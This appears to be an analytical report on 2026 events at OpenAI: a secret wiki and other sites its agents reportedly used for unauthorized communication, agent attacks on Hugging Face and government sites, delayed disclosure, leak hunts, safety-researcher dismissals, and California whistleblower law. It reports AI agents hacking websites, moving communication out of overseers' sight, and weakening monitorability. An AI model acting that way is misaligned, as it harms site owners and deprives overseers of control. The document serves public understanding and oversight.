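On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six separate groups of investigators had compared the text and usernames on the wiki with those on other websites. All the investigators who talked to Reuters agreed that the agents had used more than ten other sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Two weeks later, researchers reported undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico, according to Nolan (2026)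 in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*. Once outsiders knew what to look for, they found new cases far faster than insiders had revealed any.

### Weeks or months of silence about the wiki

Press accounts disagree about how long OpenAI kept the wiki incident to itself. In their first story, Seetharaman and Satter cited two people familiar with the matter who said that officials had learned of it "weeks ago" and kept it secret while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Five days later, the same reporters wrote that the company had kept quiet "for months" about its agents' activity on other sites. In October, Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had reportedly known about the wiki for months.

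"Weeks" is better supported because it comes from two people who knew about the matter, and the later Reuters story doesn't give a date on which OpenAI learned of anything. The months in that story probably refer to how long the activity had gone on without the public knowing. If officials learned of the wiki while investigating the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI linked to its own agents on 20 July, they had known for at most about six and a half weeks when Reuters published.

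OpenAI could settle this, but it did not say what it had known or when in its first public statement about the wiki, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). The researchers saw that OpenAI employees had visited the wiki repeatedly after the episode. The dates of those visits might show that somebody at OpenAI knew earlier, but Reuters didn't give them.

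Even a few weeks of silence would have included the release of OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, in which OpenAI wrote that it believed in sharing what it had learned with the wider community. If officials had known about the wiki for at least two weeks by 4 September, they knew about it when the report came out. OpenAI had also limited METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July (METR, 2026), which excluded the wiki's first six weeks. OpenAI may have chosen those dates simply because they fitted the attack.

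OpenAI gave two explanations for not disclosing the incident. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity wasn't related to Hugging Face, so it didn't belong in the report about Hugging Face. OpenAI later said it had decided not to announce the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. These statements are compatible, but together they mean that the incident was too different to include in the existing report, yet too similar to incidents already shared to announce separately. A lab could use this reasoning to avoid disclosing almost anything after its first bad incident.

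The European Commission may have known about the incident before the public did. It confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered it.

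### Who inside OpenAI knew

Nobody has published how many employees knew about the wiki. Reuters cited two people on when officials had learned of it and four on an argument about what to do next, and the two groups may overlap. More people must have known, including officials, investigators and probably lawyers, but the total could easily have been a few dozen out of a staff of thousands.

Some of them raised concerns inside the company. According to the four people, investigators who wanted to look more closely at this kind of agent activity met resistance from others at OpenAI, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan's September article says employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, but the Reuters story describes resistance to a wider investigation, not pressure to stay silent.

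It isn't clear whether anyone went to a reporter before Von Arx and Byrd did. Reuters based its story on their report and used insiders to establish that OpenAI had already known. The 24 July article on Hugging Face also quoted insiders after the main facts were public. Similarly, in 2024, former employees gave Vox hundreds of pages of exit documents when a reporter was already asking about them.

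Insiders find it easier to talk to a reporter who already has most of the story. They don't have to persuade anyone that something happened, and the company can't easily tell which of many people confirmed it. They may also feel less disloyal, because the news is coming out anyway. This kind of help is valuable to a rival lab, but it depends on somebody else finding the first clue.

Employees who knew about the wiki could also have told Congress. After the Hugging Face attack, two members, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. There is no public sign that any employee wrote to either of them. Perhaps nobody who knew about the wiki had heard of the letter, or they assumed the company's lawyers were handling it.

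### What exposure cost OpenAI

Exposure had more serious consequences in 2026 than in 2024. By early October, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, had begun investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The US Treasury secretary said that OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for its agents' attacks. Albanese told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

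OpenAI also disclosed more. It told Reuters in September that it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly, and by 1 October it had alerted more than 100 organisations. It promised to publish a framework for reporting such incidents. The company probably would not have done all this so quickly if the researchers had not found the wiki.

OpenAI kept releasing products, though. Astra came out the day before the wiki story, and by the end of September OpenAI had added two more models and a line of always-on agents to Astra's system card. Investigations that take months or years may matter less to a company than a product that starts selling immediately.

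### Why one secret leaked and the other did not

Reporters' interests explain part of the difference. The Information's subscribers include investors and people at rival companies, who would pay to know how OpenAI had improved its new model. OpenAI was already promoting Astra, so reporters had reason to ask their contacts there about it. In June, a tip that some agents were leaving messages on an obscure German wiki might have sounded more like spam than news. But after the Hugging Face attack, any reporter would have wanted the story, and Reuters made it an exclusive. Commercial interest can't explain why nobody brought it to reporters in August.

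The number of insiders probably matters more. OpenAI had to train Astra, test it and prepare it for customers, and many of the engineers involved would have needed to know about the looping. Suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of telling a reporter in a given month. The chance that at least one tells that month is 95% if 300 people know, but 18% if only 20 do. The real figures for Astra and the wiki are unknown, but a gap of this size would be enough to explain why only the Astra secret leaked.

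Insiders may also have had longer to leak Astra's design. They may have known about it for many months, and about the wiki incident for only a few weeks. OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the wiki incident for most of the time it was secret. The same may be true of the Medicare case, since nothing shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about it in June or July. Employees can't leak what their employer's software has done if no one there has noticed it, and such incidents will become more common as labs hand more of their work to agents.

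Of the two secrets, the one that leaked was legally riskier to disclose. Astra's architecture was very probably a trade secret, so whoever revealed it took a serious risk. An employee who reported the wiki incident to a government agency would have been in a stronger position. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says that California law protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they report internally or to the government, but not when they go to the press or a private organisation.

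OpenAI's lawyers, however, were closely involved in the agent incidents, and state attorneys general and members of Congress were already asking questions. Few employees have read the statute, and they react to the risk they perceive. Staff who had just sat through meetings with lawyers might have felt much more at risk than an engineer chatting about architecture, whatever the law said.

It is harder to tell whether staff thought there was any wrongdoing to report. The person who described Astra's design may have been worried about safety, as the headline suggests, or may just have enjoyed knowing something interesting. In the wiki case, at least some investigators thought OpenAI should be doing more and said so internally. Others may have agreed with the company that it was one more case of a known problem. Satter and Seetharaman wrote that the agents' behaviour on the other sites fell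 short of hacking. An employee who thinks something is embarrassing but not dangerous has little reason to risk their career by disclosing it.

So moral concern doesn't seem to explain why one secret leaked and the other didn't. The one that leaked was more widely known and more commercially interesting, but it may not have been more serious. This is moderately good news for anyone relying on leaks to expose a forbidden training run, because such a run would also involve many engineers and interest reporters. It would leave nothing on public websites for researchers like Von Arx to find, so insiders would matter more than they did with the wiki.

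But Astra differs from a secretly broken pause in that OpenAI wanted the world to know the model existed and hid only how it worked. Reporters knew its name, roughly when it would come out and whom to ask. A lab secretly breaking a pause would hide the model itself, so reporters would have to suspect something before they had a reason to question its engineers.

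## Leak hunts, closed projects and the dismissal of three safety researchers

AI labs are making it harder for staff to find out about projects they don't work on, and riskier to talk about the ones they do. The main reason they give is espionage, which is a real danger. But an employee who wants to expose a secret breach of a safety commitment faces the same access restrictions and monitoring as a spy. In October 2026, a month after the Astra leak, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said OpenAI had told them the problem was how they talked to outside safety groups.

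### Closed projects and leak hunts

When OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it put the project in what staff called a "tent". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that people working on o1 had to check that a colleague was in the tent before discussing the project in shared parts of the office. Leopold Aschenbrenner had recommended this kind of compartmentalisation.

By November 2026 OpenAI had also walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to a newer Financial Times report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

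The labs have also recruited from the intelligence services. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk.

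OpenAI reportedly uses its own technology to look for leakers. In February 2026 The Information, citing a person familiar with the matter, described a method that The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises:

1. A news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, and the security team feeds the text into a special version of ChatGPT.
2. The model searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails for the information in the story.
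3. It picks out the files or channels that contained the information and shows who had access to them.

It is unclear whether this has caught anyone. A match shows only who could have leaked something. The list would leave out someone who heard the secret over lunch, and it would include dozens of people who had opened the right document and told nobody. But a security team can interview the people on a short list, and employees who know about the tool may stay quiet even if it doesn't work well.

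Rivals would find a detailed leak much more convincing than a vague one, but its source would also be much easier to find, so an insider has to choose between credibility and safety. Suppose 300 people had access to a file mentioning a forbidden training run. If a story says only that the run exists, any of them could be the source. If it also names the data centre, gives the start date and quotes a memo, perhaps six people had access to all of that.

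### The case for secrecy

These measures address a serious threat. Anthropic told investors, in a filing that Constantin quotes, that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that, before the three dismissals, authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. An accusation isn't proof, but a company in that position would be careless not to scrutinize its own staff.

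Theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would be bad for safety as well as for profits. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's misuse filters or monitoring, and can train it further. If several labs agreed to pause, a government outside the agreement could steal the best model and continue developing it, so even a lab that kept its promise would have good reason to tighten security.

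This makes tighter security hard for rivals to interpret. A lab that suddenly closed off a floor of its building during a pause might be hiding a forbidden training run or protecting the model it had stopped training.

### Guarding weights without hiding projects

A spy and an informant both take information out of a lab against its wishes, and the lab's controls can't detect their motives. But they usually want different things, and a spy may want a frontier model's weights, which make up a very large file. A lab can protect the weights by limiting how much data leaves its servers or by requiring several people to approve each copy. Neither measure makes it harder for an informant to tell someone that a training run is going on.

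Methods are harder to protect, because a researcher can explain a valuable one in a conversation. A lab has to restrict who knows them and whom those people talk to. However, rivals checking whether a lab is keeping to a pause don't need to know its methods. The lab could confine those to a small team and still tell all its staff which large training runs were under way, how big they were and when they began. Spies would get some idea of where to look, and competitors could learn something from the size of the runs, but this would reveal far less than the methods would.

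The measures differ a lot in how they affect someone who wants to report a forbidden run:

| Measure | Effect on a spy | Effect on an informant |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying weights | Makes the model much harder to steal | Almost none |
| Identity checks on applicants | Keeps out some people using false names | Little, unless managers also screen out likely objectors |
| Closed rooms and buildings | Hides methods and plans from most staff | Fewer colleagues see anything worth reporting |
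| Hiding which projects exist | Leaves the spy unsure what to look for | Most staff can't tell that there is a breach |
| Matching news stories with messages and access records | Little, because spies rarely publish what they steal | A direct threat to anyone who talks to a reporter |

OpenAI's ChatGPT tool is the hardest of these to justify as a defence against spies, because it starts from a published news story. It could serve the legitimate aim of protecting trade secrets from competitors who read the news, but its main targets are people who talk to the press.

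Telling staff about every large run would not help them recognise a breach of an agreement to avoid a particular technique, such as the recurrent depth that OpenAI reportedly used in Astra. They would have to know something about the model's design, which is what the lab most wants to protect.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to OpenAI's work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no examples.

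All three had strong ties to other parts of the field. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Such contacts are useful in safety work, but news also travels between labs through them, so a security team might reasonably worry about them.

Korbak, who had publicly backed OpenAI's explanation for Astra's lower monitorability, was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported his account that he was called to a meeting with the head of safety and learned that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told him, but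 did not put in writing, that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR.

Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but spent part of his time trying to arrange a safety commitment between companies. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece that Koch (2026) wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, quotes this remark. The piece supports the researchers, and its writers help AI whistleblowers.

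Wang helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to outside groups. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that IT didn't remove it when she asked. By her account, she then opened a sensitive message by accident, because her inbox mixed the executive's mail with her own, and told the executive within minutes.

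If her account is complete, dismissal looks like a very harsh response to an IT error. If OpenAI found something else, she may not know the real reason. Either way, her account isn't entirely consistent with her warning to former colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied that they were the source of The Information's story about Astra and said they didn't know who was. They said the story had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit designs that people can't monitor. That is plausible, since companies will be less willing to discuss their designs with each other if the details may end up in the press.

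They also defended their dealings with outsiders. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". They said that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini there had been a number of violations and did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face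 attack.

So the two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether anyone broke them. OpenAI could support its claim by publishing the rules and the dates they took effect. It may have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees' conduct in detail, but those wouldn't prevent it from publishing a general policy.

According to later reports, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to delete automatically. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) described Greenblatt as a researcher at Redwood Research at the time. Redwood, a safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI with METR after the attack. Greenblatt was also one of the harshest public critics of Astra's reported design.

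Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Many people who care about privacy use them, and AI safety researchers worry about hackers more than most. But they make it impossible to confirm that a conversation was harmless, and OpenAI's security staff might have found it suspicious that employees with access to its most sensitive work used them. An insider who takes sensible precautions against a leak hunt can look guilty as a result.

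The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They presumably mean without permission, since Korbak could hardly have helped METR investigate a breach without telling it anything confidential. Several important facts are still unknown:

- **What they allegedly shared.** Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal describes suspected leaks of model designs, which would be a different kind of secret.
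- **Which rules OpenAI thinks each of them broke.** The company has made one general accusation against all three, while the reasons they say they were given differ.
- **Whether OpenAI suspected them of the Astra leak.** They denied it because of rumours among staff, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of it.
- **What happened with a board-level memo.** The letter mentions a rumour that someone had shared one. The three say OpenAI never raised it with them.

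It is too early to say whether the three researchers were whistleblowers. An employee who carefully shares technical details with an approved evaluator is doing their job, but one who shares them without permission may be leaking, and either may be motivated by safety. If OpenAI is right that the researchers broke its rules, the law probably doesn't protect what they did.

### The commitment Balesni was working on

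Korbak and Balesni led the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Pachocki also signed. Balesni was trying to get companies to go beyond its recommendations and commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

According to Korbak and colleagues, he discussed the work with OpenAI's board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it. Pachocki had said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race towards designs that nobody could monitor. There is no public sign that the companies have reached an agreement, or that anyone at OpenAI has taken over Balesni's part in the talks.

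A commitment of this kind would have been a useful test of informal verification because it would have been a promise between rivals, unlike the compute pledge or the White House commitments. Each company would have given up a possible advantage because the others were doing the same, so each would have had a reason to watch for cheating.

The need for one seems to have grown since the dismissals. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It credits Korbak for work he did before he left. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models AISI tested before release.

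But if OpenAI's prediction is right, a strict promise would also be very hard to keep. The three researchers wanted companies to stop pursuing developments that further reduce monitorability for as long as they rely on it for safety. If greater intelligence itself reduces monitorability, that could rule out most progress. A narrower agreement might forbid only particular design choices, such as the architecture changes that OpenAI's study found improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down.

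Negotiators would then have to describe the forbidden designs precisely enough for every company to know what it was giving up, which is difficult when the designs are trade secrets. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, but a security team and a negotiator could easily disagree about what is sensitive. Even offering to give up a design tells a rival that the company has considered it.

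Checking compliance would be even harder. Outsiders can test how well a released model hides its reasoning, but they couldn't tell from a bad result whether the developer had used a forbidden design. They would need an evaluator with access to the architecture or an insider willing to describe it. OpenAI had just dismissed two researchers who understood the issue unusually well and had many contacts outside the company.

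### Whether the dismissals discourage ordinary contact

The three researchers worried most about the people still at OpenAI. They wrote that reports and rumours about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outsiders as they had before. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, nobody could tell where the limits were.

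OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. There is a good argument for strict rules on sharing information. If safety researchers could share whatever they thought outsiders needed to know, spies would seek jobs in safety research. Small outside groups also probably have weaker security than OpenAI, so a design detail may be easier to steal from an evaluator's phone than from the company's servers. And executives are less likely to let evaluators in if they can't rely on staff to respect the limits on what evaluators may see. Joshua Achiam made a similar argument in 2024 about the bargain that lets safety staff speak freely.

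OpenAI may have had good grounds for all three dismissals and still have frightened people who had done nothing wrong. If employees aren't told why colleagues were dismissed, they may avoid anything that resembles what those colleagues were doing, not mainly what a clear rule would forbid. An employee who has to answer an evaluator's questions might now give the shortest truthful answer and volunteer nothing.

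The evidence that this has happened is thin. It comes mostly from the three researchers, who no longer work there and have an obvious interest in the dispute, though they presumably still hear from friends inside. They also say they didn't tell the press about their dismissals. If so, someone else did, either on the company's behalf or against its wishes. If it was against the company's wishes, at least one person was still willing to talk.

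The dismissals came at an awkward time for OpenAI. On 12 September Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Later that month Greg Brockman signed a White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to Koch, the dismissals came two days after Brockman signed. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to give METR less access or none.

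Nolan thinks OpenAI is distinguishing between approved and unapproved sharing. Any lab that admits evaluators has to do this. But if the lab alone decides what staff may share and can change the rules without telling anyone, evaluators will mainly learn what its managers want them to know. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups, which would help honest employees and make real violations easier to prove.

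A rival lab that relies on leaks should also account for increased fear among OpenAI's staff. In the earlier invented example, six months without a disclosure lowered the estimated chance of a breach from 20% to 11%. If fear halved the chance that insiders would expose a breach, from 50% to 25%, the same six months would lower the estimate only to 16%.

### Questions from Congress

Representative Greg Casar of Texas began pressing OpenAI for information before the dismissals. On 10 August he led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures. Both companies answered in part, but Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been open enough.

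When the dismissals became public, Casar wrote that it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Few people outside the company could have known then whether he was right. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

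The lawmakers' letter also described an unheeded internal warning. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August reply to Casar.

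If this account is accurate, the two employees raised the problem internally, as companies usually ask worried staff to do. Their warning could have mattered a great deal. On the day of Casar's letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors, when run on a replay of the events, had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead. But the public and rival labs learned of the employees' warning only after the breach.

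The 20 members of Congress also asked OpenAI to continue its pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of those models from 20 September to 1 October. If they meant this pause, it had ended four weeks before their request.

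## What whistleblower law protects

Most leading American labs have their headquarters in California, so state law largely determines what their staff can safely report. Until 2026 it protected people who reported that their employer had broken a law. That protection left out many of the risks from AI, as the Right to Warn signatories had complained. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives AI labs some legal duties, and their staff can report breaches of them. It also protects some employees who report grave dangers even if the lab has broken no law.

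### Who can report what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer that fails to comply can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

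An older statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects all employees who report a suspected violation of any law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Those laws now include SB 53.

SB 53 also lets "covered employees" report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee who can investigate.

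It isn't clear who is covered. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the definition might include everyone who works on information security, because some thefts of model weights are critical safety incidents. On a narrow reading, it might include only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophes. Contractors have neither kind of protection, although labs often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. The definition doesn't mention former employees either, although they made many of the public accusations against OpenAI in 2024.

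FindLaw has the definition of a catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
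- escape the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very serious dangers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which discusses an early draft of the bill, gives the example of a model that is extremely good at helping terrorists build conventional bombs. An employee who reported it would probably have had no protection under that draft, and the final text has the same gap.

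### Retaliation and the anonymous channel

A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. The law's early draft mentioned only rules, regulations and policies, and LawAI warned that it might not cover individual confidentiality agreements. The final version covers contracts, so a confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general.

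Labs that dismiss a critic usually give some other reason. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for a covered employee to win. The employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the executive's concerns, as described, were not about a catastrophic risk, so this part of SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped her.

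According to the text on FindLaw, a judge can also block retaliation while a case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. LawAI notes that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. The company has to give the person who made the report monthly updates, and show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to show a report to an officer or director who is accused in it. OpenAI's board might have learned about the Indian test sooner through such a channel.

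However, SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to work out who sent an anonymous report. If only 20 people can use the channel, the company might identify the sender quickly. LawAI also notes that an employee may use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause", which is a higher standard. Someone who was sincere but had weak evidence could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

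### How late amendments narrowed the bill

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected contractors, board members, corporate officers and all employees. Lawmakers removed many of these protections between 2 and 5 September 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An expert panel appointed by the governor had recommended in June that the state protect all workers, including contractors.

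Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies were worried about bad publicity and their trade secrets. He thought protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't remember the details of the late changes, and his office declined to say who had asked for them.

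Covered employees may report a foreseeable risk before it causes harm, so the Public Press seems too pessimistic in arguing that the final law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that term helps define who is covered. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy made a better criticism, that an employee would need a crystal ball to know whether a danger was big enough to qualify.

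The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists other changes. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and allowed a company to defend a false statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. An auditor might have caught a lab ignoring its own framework even if no one had reported it. The amendments therefore made enforcement depend more on employees while protecting fewer of the people who work at the labs.

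### Use of the law in 2026

No insider is publicly known to have used SB 53 to report a lab in the law's first eleven months. Some may have done so without the public knowing, because reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public-records law. The attorney general's first summary of these reports isn't due until 2027 and will contain only anonymous totals.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The attack had been public since July,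 so the state didn't need a whistleblower to learn of it.

### An engineer whose lab is breaking a pause

Suppose that two labs in California have agreed to pause large training runs. An engineer who keeps the chips running at one of them, a large developer under SB 53, finds out that a run has continued under another name. She is an employee but not on the safety team, so she is probably not "covered". The law's protection depends on what the lab has broken and whom she tells:

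| What the lab has broken | She tells a manager or the attorney general | She tells METR, a reporter or the rival lab |
|---|---|---|
| A private promise, and it has made no false statement about keeping it | Probably no protection | No protection |
| A private promise that it falsely claims to be keeping | Possibly protected | No protection |
| A promise in its published safety framework | Protected | No protection |

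Breaking a private agreement with another company doesn't normally violate any statute, so section 1102.5 wouldn't help her. A colleague on the safety team would have a somewhat better chance, because he could report the run if he had reasonable cause to think the new model might escape control and cause enormous damage. The lab could reply that both companies had done similar runs until the day the pause began, and that nobody had called those a specific danger.

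Her position would be stronger if the lab had made a false statement. SB 53 forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The text doesn't limit this to public statements. If the lab assured its rival in writing that the run had stopped, and the pause was meant to prevent a catastrophe, the assurance might be illegal, and any employee could then report it. No court is known to have ruled on this reading, but it could matter a lot because a lab that secretly breaks a pause will often have to lie to someone.

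An engineer who reports that her lab has broken a promise to pause has the most protection if the lab wrote the pause into its published framework. SB 53 makes that promise a legal duty, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken it, without having to show that the training run is dangerous. Labs that want to make a pause easier to trust could each put it in their frameworks, in words clear enough for an engineer to recognise a violation.

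This has two weaknesses. One maximum penalty of $1 million would hardly deter a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in that much in less than 18 hours. The lab can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It might delete the pause and start training, and its rival might not find out for up to a month. That is still much shorter than most of the delays in the OpenAI cases.

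If an employee tells the attorney general that her lab breached its safety framework, the lab can't legally punish her for it. She also has some protection against a trade-secret suit, because a 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A colleague on the safety team who reported a danger that involved no illegality couldn't count on that immunity, but he could argue that a suit against him was retaliation.

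The attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline, and officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their first review. It is less clear whether they must do so afterwards, and LawAI criticises SB 53 for not guaranteeing anonymity to people who report to the state.

If she tells METR, a reporter or the rival lab, neither statute protects her, even if her own lab has plainly broken its framework. Going to the attorney general first wouldn't change this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks disclosures to outside AI safety groups "probably shouldn't be" protected. He wrote this about OpenAI's October dismissals, in a post that Nolan reproduces, but he didn't conclude that the company was right to dismiss the researchers.

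He had given a reason for such limits a year earlier. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees give valuable secrets to competitors. A lab could hire a rival's engineer, collect everything she knew and call it whistleblowing. Leaks to the public could also help criminals or foreign governments copy a dangerous capability.

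This is a strong argument against a general right to talk to outsiders. It is weaker against a right to tell the other participants in a pause that a forbidden training run exists, because they don't need to know the lab's methods. Lawmakers could protect only that disclosure. A rival lab would still benefit commercially from knowing about the run, but it would have been entitled to that information if the two companies had agreed to inspections.

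METR's position could differ from the reporter's. If the lab had invited METR to check the pause and told its engineers to answer questions, an engineer who answered would be doing her job. But AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that employers may use the fact that a disclosure was part of someone's job to deny them whistleblower protection, unless the law explicitly covers people who raise problems as part of their work. The guide also recommends protecting outside evaluators, which SB 53 doesn't do.

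### Federal, European and securities law

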